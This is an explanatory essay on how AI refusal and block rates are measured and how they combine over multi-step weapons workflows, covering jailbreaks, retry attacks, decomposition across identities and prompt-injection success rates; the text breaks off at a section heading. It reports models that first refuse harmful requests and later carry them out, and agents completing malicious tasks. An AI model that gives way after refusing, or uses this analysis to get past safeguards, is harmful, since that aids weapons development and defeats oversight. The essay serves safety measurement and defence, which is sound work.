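# Per-query refusal rates and the blocking of multi-step weapons workflows

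## What does a refusal rate measure, and what is a weapons workflow?

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that an AI model declines to answer. Companies that build the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok publish these rates in system cards, the safety documents released with new models. The requests cover whatever the company's usage policy forbids, from fraud and harassment to chemical and biological weapons. In its August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported that the model gave a harmless response to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's policy, plus or minus 0.29 percentage points. The test was single-turn, meaning the model gave one response to each query with no further exchange.

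Someone who relied on a model to build a weapon that could kill many people would need help with a series of tasks, each of which would raise several questions. Public safety depends on whether that person can get the whole series of answers, and a refusal rate of 98.76% for single requests does not establish this. At that rate, the project could be nearly hopeless or fairly easy, depending on how often the person can retry, whether a trick that works once works again, and which answers the project requires.

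### The safeguards, and attempts to get past them

Developers usually run several safeguards at once. Refusal training changes the model itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. The developer can train the model to imitate examples of good refusals, or give it pairs of responses with the harmless one labelled and train it to prefer harmless responses. A classifier guard is a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. In account enforcement, the developer looks for accounts that keep triggering the safeguards and restricts or bans them. In September 2026, OpenAI described combining refusals in its GPT-6 Astra model with classifiers around the model and offline detection and disruption of threats.

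A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to answer what its safeguards should block. Shah and colleagues doubt that training alone can ever fully prevent jailbreaks. In image recognition, they note, researchers have written more than 9,000 papers over about a decade on resisting deliberately misleading inputs, yet someone with full access to a model can still fool it easily. Safeguards are therefore layered, so that a classifier guard may catch a request the model would have answered.

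A refusal rate is narrower than the block rate, which is what an attacker cares about. The block rate is the share of harmful attempts at one question that yield no useful answer, whether because the model refuses or because a filter stops it. Each submission of the question counts as one attempt, so the same question can account for many attempts. Researchers more often report the attack success rate, which is one minus the block rate.

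### How a refusal test works

A test needs a set of harmful questions, a number of attempts at each, a grader that decides which responses count as answers, and a rule for converting the grades to a percentage. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a typical example. xAI gave the model several thousand single-turn requests in six languages, and a separate model graded whether Grok had assisted or refused. The "violation rate", the share of requests that Grok assisted with, was 0.00. A rate that rounds to 0.00 is below half a percent, so Grok could still have answered up to 19 requests in a set of 4,000. xAI tested the underlying model, so the figure apparently excludes the effect of its input filter. The only result xAI reports for the filter is that it refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge.

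A refusal rate depends on which questions are asked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that one clearly violated the relevant policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. The test wrongly counts answers to harmless prompts as failures. Easy questions have the opposite effect and make a model look safer than it is. xAI also ran an automated audit that builds detailed scenarios from handwritten starting points. In that audit, the same Grok model cooperated with misuse in chat at a rate of 0.14, compared with 0.00 on the refusal set.

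An overall refusal rate on a broad test set can also hide failures on weapons questions. If 2% of the test set concerned weapons, a model could answer every one of those questions and still have a 98% refusal rate.

The choice of grader can change the figure even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models (models that anyone can download), using 50 harmful requests, and compared several ways of scoring the results. The crudest searched for stock refusal phrases and counted everything else as a success. Another used a language model that scored refusals as zero and rated other responses on how specific and convincing they were. For one family of attacks, the phrase search counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), and the language model counted 4 (2.7%). Many of the responses were neither refusals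 nor answers. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses reviewed only restated the request. Those count as blocks because the attacker learned nothing. The stricter grader can also mislead on weapons requests, because a convincing answer to a technical question can be wrong.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic of a grader's mistakes. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes. On average, the test will then show

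measured success rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

If the true success rate of attacks is 1%, and a grader recognises 90% of real successes but also counts 2% of failures as successes, the measured rate is about 2.9%. More than two-thirds of the recorded successes are then grading errors. The better the safeguard, the more the published figure depends on the quality of the grading. The difference between two models with block rates of 99% and 97% may come entirely from grading.

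A model that refused everything would score 100%, and its block rate alone wouldn't show how many legitimate requests it had blocked. Developers therefore also count these false blocks. In July 2026, Anthropic reported separately on how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful single-turn requests, how often it refused benign ones, and how it behaved over several turns. OpenAI likewise judged GPT-6 Astra on both how safely it handled unsafe requests and how often it refused harmless ones.

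### Plain requests and determined ones

Most refusal tests begin with requests that state their purpose openly. These requests measure whether the model recognises harm when nobody hides it. Someone trying to get past the safeguard words the request to hide the harm, and drops any wording that does not work. Developers imitate this by wrapping the same requests in known jailbreaks, or by red teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

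Jailbreaks change these rates by very different amounts. With jailbreaks in the user's message, Grok's violation rate rose from 0.00 to 0.01, and to 0.02 in the mode where several copies of the model work together. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for cyberattack requests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The companies used different requests and different jailbreaks, and a test made of stale jailbreaks is easy to pass, so these results don't show that xAI's models resist jailbreaks better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's figures also count only refusals by the model, so its classifiers may stop some of the 8.5% of requests that GPT-6 Astra didn't refuse.

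A block rate can also fall when harmful requests are undisguised. xAI ran AgentHarm, a public test of whether a model will carry out explicitly malicious tasks, such as fraud or cybercrime, instead of just answering a question. Without any jailbreaks, Grok's violation rate was 0.30. Its good behaviour in chat evidently did not fully extend to multi-step tasks.

Any result from adversarial testing also depends on how much effort the testers put in. Shah and colleagues note that a real attacker may work much harder than a company's testers, and suggest giving the testers advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser thresholds. A block rate measured against a weak red team is best read as an upper bound on the block rate a determined attacker would face.

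### Three quantities behind one percentage

A hypothetical weapons project has five steps, A to E, that run from planning to use. The argument does not depend on what the steps contain. Each step raises two questions that the attacker cannot answer alone, so the attacker needs ten answers in all. The workflow is the whole series of steps, and the completion rate is the probability that the attacker obtains every answer the workflow needs from the model.

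If the attacker submits each question twenty times, for 200 attempts, and the safeguards block 190 of them, the block rate is 95%. What the attacker learns depends on which questions the ten useful answers address.

| Where the ten useful answers fall | Attempts blocked | Questions never answered | Workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one question in step A | 95% | 9 of 10 | Not completed |
| Spread over nine questions, with none for one question in step D | 95% | 1 of 10 | Not completed |
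| One on each question | 95% | 0 of 10 | Completed |

A headline of "95% blocked" could refer to any of three quantities: the chance that the safeguards block one attempt, the chance that a question is never answered, or the chance that the workflow is never completed. The middle row shows that a per-question figure doesn't determine whether the attacker completes the workflow. A single unanswered question is enough to stop the attacker if the project depends on it, but not if the attacker can look up the answer elsewhere.

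Researchers regularly confuse the first two quantities in published work. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the term "attack success rate" is misleading because the figure usually counts the goals an attacker reached, not the attacks that worked. In one comparison they examined, a new method scored 89% and an established one 31%, but the new method had 392 responses per request in which to succeed once, while the established one had a single response. If each attempt at a request had a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 98% of the time.

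Nguyen and colleagues measured the difference directly on Llama 2, a small Meta model from 2023. When the model responded once to each of the 50 requests, with no jailbreak, none counted as a success. When the researchers submitted each request 100 times in exactly the same words, half of the requests counted as successes under the language-model grader. The 50% figure is not a reliable estimate for current systems, because the model is old and had no classifier guard or account enforcement around it, some of its responses were incoherent, and nobody had checked the grader against human judgement. But the experiment shows that a model's refusal on the first attempt is weak evidence of how it will respond on the hundredth.

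Even an accurate average success rate per attempt does not determine how many questions a model will leave unanswered after repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings that control how much a model's responses differ from one try to the next. Across most settings, the average success rate for a single response stayed near 20%. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the responses became more varied, because more requests had moved from practically no chance of success to a small one. This matters for a workflow because an attacker who needs ten particular answers gains little from one question that the model answers every time, and a lot from a small chance of an answer to each of the other nine.

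### The missing link to risk

In an April 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues acknowledged the gap between such measurements and risk. They want developers to justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe. The argument can rest on the model's lack of a dangerous capability, but if the model has one, the argument has to rest on red teaming of the safeguards. They write that current red teaming can quantify how difficult the capability is to reach, but "more research is needed to relate that to overall risk". They also say the methods for turning such tests into a number that could settle a release decision are "underdeveloped".

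The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its rules for severe risks, allows for tests in which "the refusal rate and jailbreak robustness together" imply that attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards. The company then assesses the remaining risk using that finding, along with the scale of the release, what other public models already offer, and the record of past incidents. The framework is more specific than the 2025 paper about which inputs count, but it has no rule for combining them, and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

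In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also treats finding metrics of safeguard strength, and thresholds on them, that correspond to a given level of risk as an open challenge. AISI proposes using the effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards as an input to a model of uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success from having access to the AI.

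Uplift is a demanding standard that red teaming, as commonly practised, does not meet. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, without measuring whether a person could have acted on the content or could have managed just as well with a search engine. The objection also applies to whole workflows, because an attacker with all ten answers still has to carry out steps A to E, and some of the answers may have been available in a library already.

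## How many questions would an attacker need answered?

The figure of ten answers in the example of steps A to E was invented. Published estimates for a real project range from dozens to thousands of queries and rest mostly on judgement. The number matters because each additional question gives the safeguards another chance to block the attacker or expose the account.

The number of questions an attacker would need answered for a given weapon depends on what the attacker already knows, what other sources offer, how much each response helps, and how often the work goes wrong. The published estimates count queries, which can far outnumber the answers the attacker needs.

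### Who estimates the number, and on what grounds

The reasoning behind the lowest estimate first appears in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which the company published when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Anthropic had consulted biosecurity specialists at Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, and had met a broader set of experts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It concluded that the projects it worries about demand a lot of knowledge and skill, fail easily, and often have at least one bottleneck, a step that every available route must pass through and where projects usually fail. Most of the ways a model could help would therefore involve slow processes that require repeated interactions. For the same reason, Anthropic did not design the safeguards to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, although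 the safeguards often block such requests. The company did not yet give a number of questions, and it withheld the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging attempts.

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic expects the key processes to take months, and assumes that non-experts would need "substantial and persistent guidance, involving dozens of queries" over weeks, if not months. Outsiders have little means of checking this figure, because Anthropic did not publish a derivation and a list of the questions would itself be dangerous. The figure is the company's reason for worrying most about jailbreaks that work across a whole domain, and less about those that work only briefly.

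Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assumed a much longer workflow when he considered the problem in the days of GPT-4 and Claude 2, with at least hundreds of queries and possibly thousands. He had in mind a small team without top experts, who would get stuck on their own and use a model in place of human specialists who would refuse to advise them. Such a team, he thought, would need many hours of advice rather than five minutes. He also saw no reason to think that a model could effectively answer a question as broad as how to build the weapon, so he expected at least a moderate amount of back-and-forth. He said that he was not a biosecurity expert and did not know whether his assumption was right. He acknowledged an alternative view in which as few as one to thirty queries are dangerous, because the model occasionally gives an extremely good answer,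 such as a strong high-level idea or a pointer to the ideal source. He thought this sort of help probably mattered less, but that the disagreement might depend on it.

Both estimates concern non-experts working on biological weapons. For cybercrime, Greenblatt instead reasoned that thousands of people already hack for pay, so a model adds to the harm mainly by making their labour cheaper, unless it is far better than they are. Keeping the damage below $100 million might then require only limiting criminal queries to about 100,000 across all users. Counting the questions one attacker needs makes most sense for a project that would fail without expert advice.

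Anthropic still relied on the idea of a long workflow in its next risk report, published in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company had discovered that for eleven months its biological classifier guards did not run on the platforms through which contractors give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic used a model to search what they had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have served good or harmful purposes. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short.

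Short conversations are reassuring only if a weapons project needs a lot of help, and even then a person can spread the project over many conversations. The figures average about 2,660 exchanges per person, far more than dozens. The search of the transcripts is therefore better evidence than the length of the conversations. Anthropic revised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low" because it had not considered these platforms at the time. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took the revision as a hint that there may be further errors.

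### A plan written in two days

In an Anthropic trial, which the company summarised in February 2026, participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used Claude with its safeguards removed, and a control group had the internet but none of Anthropic's models. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Plans made with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, and the control group's plans scored 25%, a ratio Anthropic reports as 2.53. The ratios for two less capable models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, were 1.70 and 1.53. Anthropic had set its threshold for stricter safeguards at a ratio of 2.8.

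Every participant's plan still contained critical failures. A rubric gives credit for the correct parts of a plan, but a single mistake can make a project fail. The figure of 2.53 is a ratio of rubric scores, so the chance of success may not have risen nearly as much. Someone who followed one of these plans would eventually get stuck and have to ask for more help. These failures are the best available evidence that a single session with a model of that generation was not enough.

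Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. It asked experts with doctorates to work out a step-by-step protocol for a more demanding task, and reported an average of 5.6 critical failures for Opus 4.6. The company decided beforehand that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out the higher level of danger it was testing for. The task and the people were different, so the result can't show whether novices' plans have improved since Opus 4.

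Anthropic finds it hard to say what such scores mean for someone running a complex project over several months. It doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, and its tests use safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Experts also disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical ability to turn written instructions into results.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help with the practical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, with no safety classifiers running. The other 76 had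 only the internet. Both groups had the same five tasks: a preliminary test of basic skill, three tasks forming the core sequence, and a final measurement task. Participants had to work out how to do each task and which materials to use, and they could try as often as they liked.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The group with models had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all the people enrolled. The clearest difference was on one of the core tasks, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

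After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical analysis to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the models may not have helped at all, but the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, the share of people who got that far was larger among those with access to the models.

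People could do better at nearly every step and show no measurable improvement on the whole sequence if the help is spread unevenly. A gain of 1.4 times on each of three independent tasks would multiply completions by about 2.7, so evenly spread help should be more visible in the sequence than in its parts. But suppose that without a model the chances of success on the three core tasks are 55%, 20% and 60%. The first figure is roughly the one from the trial, and the other two are invented. The chance of completing all three is then 6.6%. If a model raises the first chance to 69% and leaves the others unchanged, the chance of completion rises to 8.3%. In a group of 77, that is about six people instead of five, a difference that no trial of this size could detect. Doubling the 20% chance instead would double the number who finish.

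The models' help in the trial seems to have been uneven. They gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for the task on which participants did best. In another core task, the models had to analyse data and recommend materials, and they often got this wrong. People without models were ahead at only one of the 22 steps, the final stage of that task. The deadline also mattered, because participants who had made more progress but hadn't finished when the eight weeks ended still counted as failures.

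The trial was also too small, given how few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% would complete the sequence without models and 40.4% with them. At the completion rate they observed, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models reducing the number of people who finish or more than doubling it. It does count against a very large effect of the kind the researchers had allowed for, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

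The completion rates also don't describe a whole project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real project would be harder in each of these ways. On the other hand, the participants had only four hours of training in using a model and could use one only during the sessions.

### Questions asked and answers needed

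Unlike the estimates, the trial counted the prompts people sent. Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 a day. People attended 37 sessions on average, so that comes to roughly 850 prompts each, and 73 of the 77 still did not complete the core sequence. At first sight, this favours Greenblatt's estimate of hundreds of questions over Anthropic's estimate of dozens.

But participants lost nothing by sending a prompt, so they had no reason to save the models for the questions that mattered. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that much of what they needed was available elsewhere. Heavier use of the models also did not predict success on the one task that enough people completed for Hong and colleagues to check. An attacker who expected to be blocked would ask the model only for what no other source could supply.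 The two estimates may therefore be compatible, because an attacker might ask several hundred questions, mostly ordinary ones about laboratory work, while the project depends on only a few dozen of the answers. If so, the completion rate depends on the smaller number, and most of the attacker's questions would be harmless.

The smaller number also depends on the attacker. Anthropic's assumption of dozens is about non-experts. A trained scientist already knows much of the workflow, can ask more precise questions, and is more likely to recognise a wrong answer. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked several scientists and state-backed research groups who were using Claude for potentially dangerous biological work, although it could not always tell weapons research from medicine. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons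 With Claude* that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said such users rarely ask a model outright to build a weapon, and that the danger comes from incremental and highly specialised assistance. His account is consistent with a long series of questions, but a skilled user's series could be much shorter than the one Anthropic assumes for a novice.

### Is the number falling?

Anthropic admits that a non-expert might make a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It says it can't be confident about this, but it expects that people with months to spend are far more likely to benefit from sustained help than from one conversation. If that is wrong, Anthropic has less confidence in its safeguards, but it argues that its classifier guards still offer protection because they are meant to block brief requests as well as long projects, and because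 many jailbreaks appear to make the model's answers worse. In both 2025 and 2026, it listed how long an attacker needs access among the assumptions it would keep under review.

The critical failures in the planning trial are evidence against the single-session worry, but that trial tested Claude Opus 4, an older model, and the laboratory trial is nearly as old. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that models such as Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, and that its newer models can handle far more complex scientific tasks. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, doesn't provide the missing evidence, because none of its biological cases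 involved the company's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

Anthropic's approach to Fable 5 depends less on any particular estimate of how many answers an attacker needs. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company explains that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because sophisticated users know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A block that broad could work even if an attacker needed only a few answers, but it also wrongly blocks a very large number of queries from legitimate biologists.

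A critic replying to Greenblatt took the worry further. He accepted that layered safeguards were the best near-term answer to misuse, but expected models to become better than any human in some fields that matter for weapons. A few queries that slipped past the safeguards might then be dangerous, because the model could make significant progress on a very broad request at the first attempt. Such a model would also attract states and other well-resourced attackers, who have little reason to use a human-level model when they can hire human experts.

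Greenblatt agreed but questioned when it would happen. He replied that by the time general models are that capable, AI may already have transformed the world and made all human labour obsolete, and the problem may no longer be one for people to solve. The main exception he could imagine was a specialised system that did a massive amount of the work of biological or chemical design from end to end. He hoped such a tool would have so narrow a use that a human could screen every request, though he still found the prospect "pretty scary overall". His reply is less convincing for smaller improvements in capability. A model can reduce a workflow from several hundred queries to thirty by giving longer and more reliable answers, without outperforming all human experts or transforming the world.

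Agents illustrate this smaller change. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps from a single instruction, deciding for itself what to do next. In February 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours. It was reliable only on a much smaller set of generally simpler tasks. On one of the company's long biology tasks for agents, the model was allowed five tries and scored 0.912, above the threshold of 0.8. Later models are more capable. Based on the August report, thezvi judged the improvement from Opus 4.6 to its successor, Mythos Preview, to be equal to that of several ordinary releases.

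In the example of steps A to E, an attacker with a chatbot has to ask ten questions. With a capable agent, the same attacker might give one instruction for each step, or a single instruction for all the planning, so a safeguard that judges what the user types has five chances to refuse, or one. But the agent's work produces searches, drafts and intermediate results, all in the same record, so the amount of evidence can stay the same or grow even when the number of requests falls sharply. A classifier guard can examine all of it, and a purpose that ten separate questions would have hidden may be obvious when the whole task is in one place.

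That helps only if the safeguards work as well on agents as they do in chat, and Grok's refusals did not.

An agent can also shorten only the part of the project done on a computer. As long as people do the laboratory work, the attacker has to describe to the model what went wrong and ask again. Participants in the laboratory trial could do this as often as they liked for eight weeks, and most still failed. Laboratory automation could remove some of these exchanges, and Hong and colleagues give it as one reason not to treat their results as a worst case.

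## How do block rates combine across a workflow?

If attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of obtaining several answers is the product of the chances of obtaining each one, so we can calculate a completion rate from a block rate. We use 30 necessary answers as a convenient example, based on Anthropic's estimate of dozens of queries. That number, the block rates used with it, and every other figure without a named source are illustrative.

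### One attempt at each question

Let *b* be the block rate, and suppose that it is the same for every question. A single attempt succeeds with probability 1 − *b*. An attacker who needs two answers gets the first with probability 1 − *b*, and in that share of cases gets the second with probability 1 − *b* as well, so the chance of getting both is (1 − *b*)². For *n* necessary answers,

completion rate = (1 − *b*)ⁿ.

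At a block rate *b* of 10% and 30 necessary answers, the completion rate is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A safeguard that lets nine in ten requests through would therefore still stop about 96% of these attackers. Each extra necessary answer multiplies the completion rate by 1 − *b*, so longer workflows are harder to complete. At the same block rate, the completion rate is 35% for ten answers and 0.2% for sixty.

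Engineers apply the same rule to ordinary automation. *GraphFlow* (2026) reports that 97.08% of individual calls between parts of a clinical workflow succeeded, and calculates that a workflow would succeed about 86% of the time with five such calls and about 74% with ten. The paper notes that real results can be better or worse, because several failures may share one cause, such as an outage, and retries or human help can repair others. Both complications matter more when someone is attacking a safeguard, because the attacker decides when to retry and is looking for a method that works on every question.

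### Several attempts at each question

An attacker who can try again misses an answer only if every attempt at the question fails. With *k* independent attempts, the chance of that is *b*ᵏ, and the chance of at least one useful answer is 1 − *b*ᵏ. For the whole workflow,

completion rate = (1 − *b*ᵏ)ⁿ.

At a block rate of 50%, ten attempts at the same question all fail about 0.1% of the time, so a workflow that needs 30 answers can be completed about 97% of the time. At a block rate of 95%, 100 attempts at the same question all fail about 0.6% of the time, and the workflow can be completed about 84% of the time.

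| Block rate | 1 attempt per question | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | About 1 in a billion | 97% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 95% | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 | About 1 in a million | Nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 | About 1 in a million |

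The completion rate rises from near 0% to near 100% over a fairly narrow range of attempts per question. In the example of steps A to E, the attacker needed ten answers and submitted each question twenty times against a block rate of 95%. If the attempts were independent, the completion rate would be about 1%. It would be 45% with fifty attempts at each question and 94% with a hundred.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the formula by giving each necessary piece of a task its own chance of release. As the number of retries grows, the completion rate approaches 100% unless there is a necessary piece that the service never releases. A safeguard that blocks every question almost, but not quite, every time therefore only delays an attacker who can make unlimited independent attempts.

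The number of attempts an attacker needs per question also grows more slowly than the length of the workflow. Against a 95% block rate, an attacker needs about 74 attempts per question to have an even chance of completing a workflow of 30 answers. A workflow ten times as long requires only about 119, because each extra attempt per question reduces the chance of failure on every question.

The total effort still grows with the length of the workflow. At a 95% block rate, an attacker needs 20 submissions on average for each useful answer, so about 600 for 30 answers and 6,000 for 300. About 570 of the 600 would be blocked, and each block gives the developer a chance to notice and ban the account.

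The formula also assumes that the attacker can recognise a useful answer. A novice may stop at the first answer that looks plausible. If 95% of plausible answers are correct, the chance that all 30 are correct is 21%, and further attempts don't help an attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong.

### Retries in practice

Developers have published little on how success against weapons safeguards grows with the number of attempts. The closest figures are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page. The attacker's aim is different, so these success rates can't be applied to weapons questions, but they can help check whether retries behave like independent attempts.

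The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 for attacks on a model operating a graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) has figures for two later models. The last column below applies the retry formula to each single-attempt rate.

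| Model and setting | Success in 1 attempt | Success within several attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 | 38% in 10; 99% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |

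Retries helped the attacker in every case, but always by less than the formula predicts. The shortfall is small for ten or fifteen attempts and large for a hundred or more. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but the attack success rate against it was 78.6% in another setting.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explain this kind of shortfall in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). They analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts against several leading models of the time. For each individual prompt, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average chance of failure across all the prompts fell much more slowly, because a few prompts had extremely low success rates and remained unanswered after a great many attempts. The exception was a small Llama model, for which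 the attacks eventually succeeded on every prompt.

Suppose half the questions in a test have a 10% chance of being answered at each attempt, and the other half have no chance. The average success rate is 5%. If every question had that rate, 100 attempts at each would get answers to about 99% of them. The actual share would be 50%, and more attempts would not raise it. Using an average block rate in the retry formula can therefore greatly overstate what retries achieve.

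*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts how success grows with retries by modeling how the success rate varies between questions. It uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of questions still unanswered after *N* attempts is then roughly proportional to *N* raised to the power −α. A small α means that many questions have success rates close to zero, so retries bring slow progress. From 100 attempts at each question, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

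This model gives much lower completion rates for a workflow than the simple formula does. One simulation by Feng and colleagues uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives an average block rate of about 91%. About 26% of questions would then remain unanswered after 100 attempts, and 11% after 1,000. If an attacker needed answers to 30 questions drawn at random from such a set, the completion rate after 1,000 attempts at each would be about 3%. If all 30 questions had the average block rate, completion would be practically certain. They caution that the fitted values apply only to a particular attack, model, grader and set of questions, so they cannot be used for weapons questions.

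For a given average block rate, an attacker who needs all the answers always has a lower completion rate when the block rate varies between questions. Suppose the average over 30 questions is 50% and the attacker has ten attempts at each. If the block rate is 50% on every question, the completion rate is 97%. If the safeguards instead block 1% of attempts on fifteen of the questions and 99% on the other fifteen, the completion rate is less than one in a trillion, because the attacker is very unlikely to get answers to all fifteen of the heavily blocked questions.

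Variation can also reverse comparisons between attacks. Feng and colleagues found that, against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another after one attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. A developer who ranked the two by single-attempt results would have prioritized the attack that is less successful over fifteen attempts.

Attempts at the same question may also depend on each other, for example when they belong to one conversation. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools over long tasks, measures how often a model that at first refuses a harmful request later carries it out. The rate was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Claude Opus 4.6 initially refused in 76% of the adversarial runs and gave way in 8% of those, whereas GPT-4o refused in 57% and gave way in more than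 a quarter of those. If a model keeps to its refusals, an attacker would do better to start a new conversation, and a test that counts only retries within one conversation would miss those attempts.

### Three safeguards that each block 90% of attempts

Dependence between questions can matter even more than dependence between retries. Suppose that 100 attackers each try 30 questions once, for 3,000 attempts, and that a safeguard blocks 2,700 of them. The block rate is 90%. At least three different safeguards would produce this figure:

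- A random safeguard blocks each attempt with a 90% chance, whoever makes it and whatever the question is.
- An attacker-dependent safeguard stops 90 of the 100 attackers on every question and never stops the other ten, who may have found a jailbreak that works on all 30.
- A question-dependent safeguard blocks the same 27 questions for everyone and always lets the other three through.

| Safeguard | Completion with 1 attempt per question | Completion with 50 attempts per question |
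|---|---|---|
| Random | 10⁻³⁰ | 86% |
| Attacker-dependent | 10% | 10% |
| Question-dependent | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row hold if the attacker needs at least one of the 27 blocked answers and cannot find it elsewhere. If the attacker can find all 27 elsewhere, the completion rate is 100%. The attacker-dependent figures hold only if the ninety attackers never learn the method the other ten use.

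These examples are all consistent with the multiplication rule, which in its exact form does not require independence. The completion rate is the chance of getting the first answer, times the chance of getting the second for attackers who have the first, times the chance of getting the third for attackers who have the first two, and so on. With the random safeguard, every factor is 0.1. With the attacker-dependent safeguard, the first factor is 0.1 and the other 29 are 1, because anyone who gets one answer gets them all. With the question-dependent safeguard, at least one factor is zero. Sun and colleagues use this conditional form to analyse retries, because what an attacker has already obtained or tried may affect the chance of the next success.

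An attacker with one attempt per question does best against the attacker-dependent safeguard. If the attacker has fifty attempts per question, the random safeguard is by far the weakest of the three. A developer who knows only that each safeguard blocks 90% of attempts cannot choose between them. Real safeguards probably combine all three patterns. A model's refusals vary from one response to the next, a classifier guard may consistently catch some questions, and a jailbreak helps only the people who have it.

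### When some attackers can get every answer

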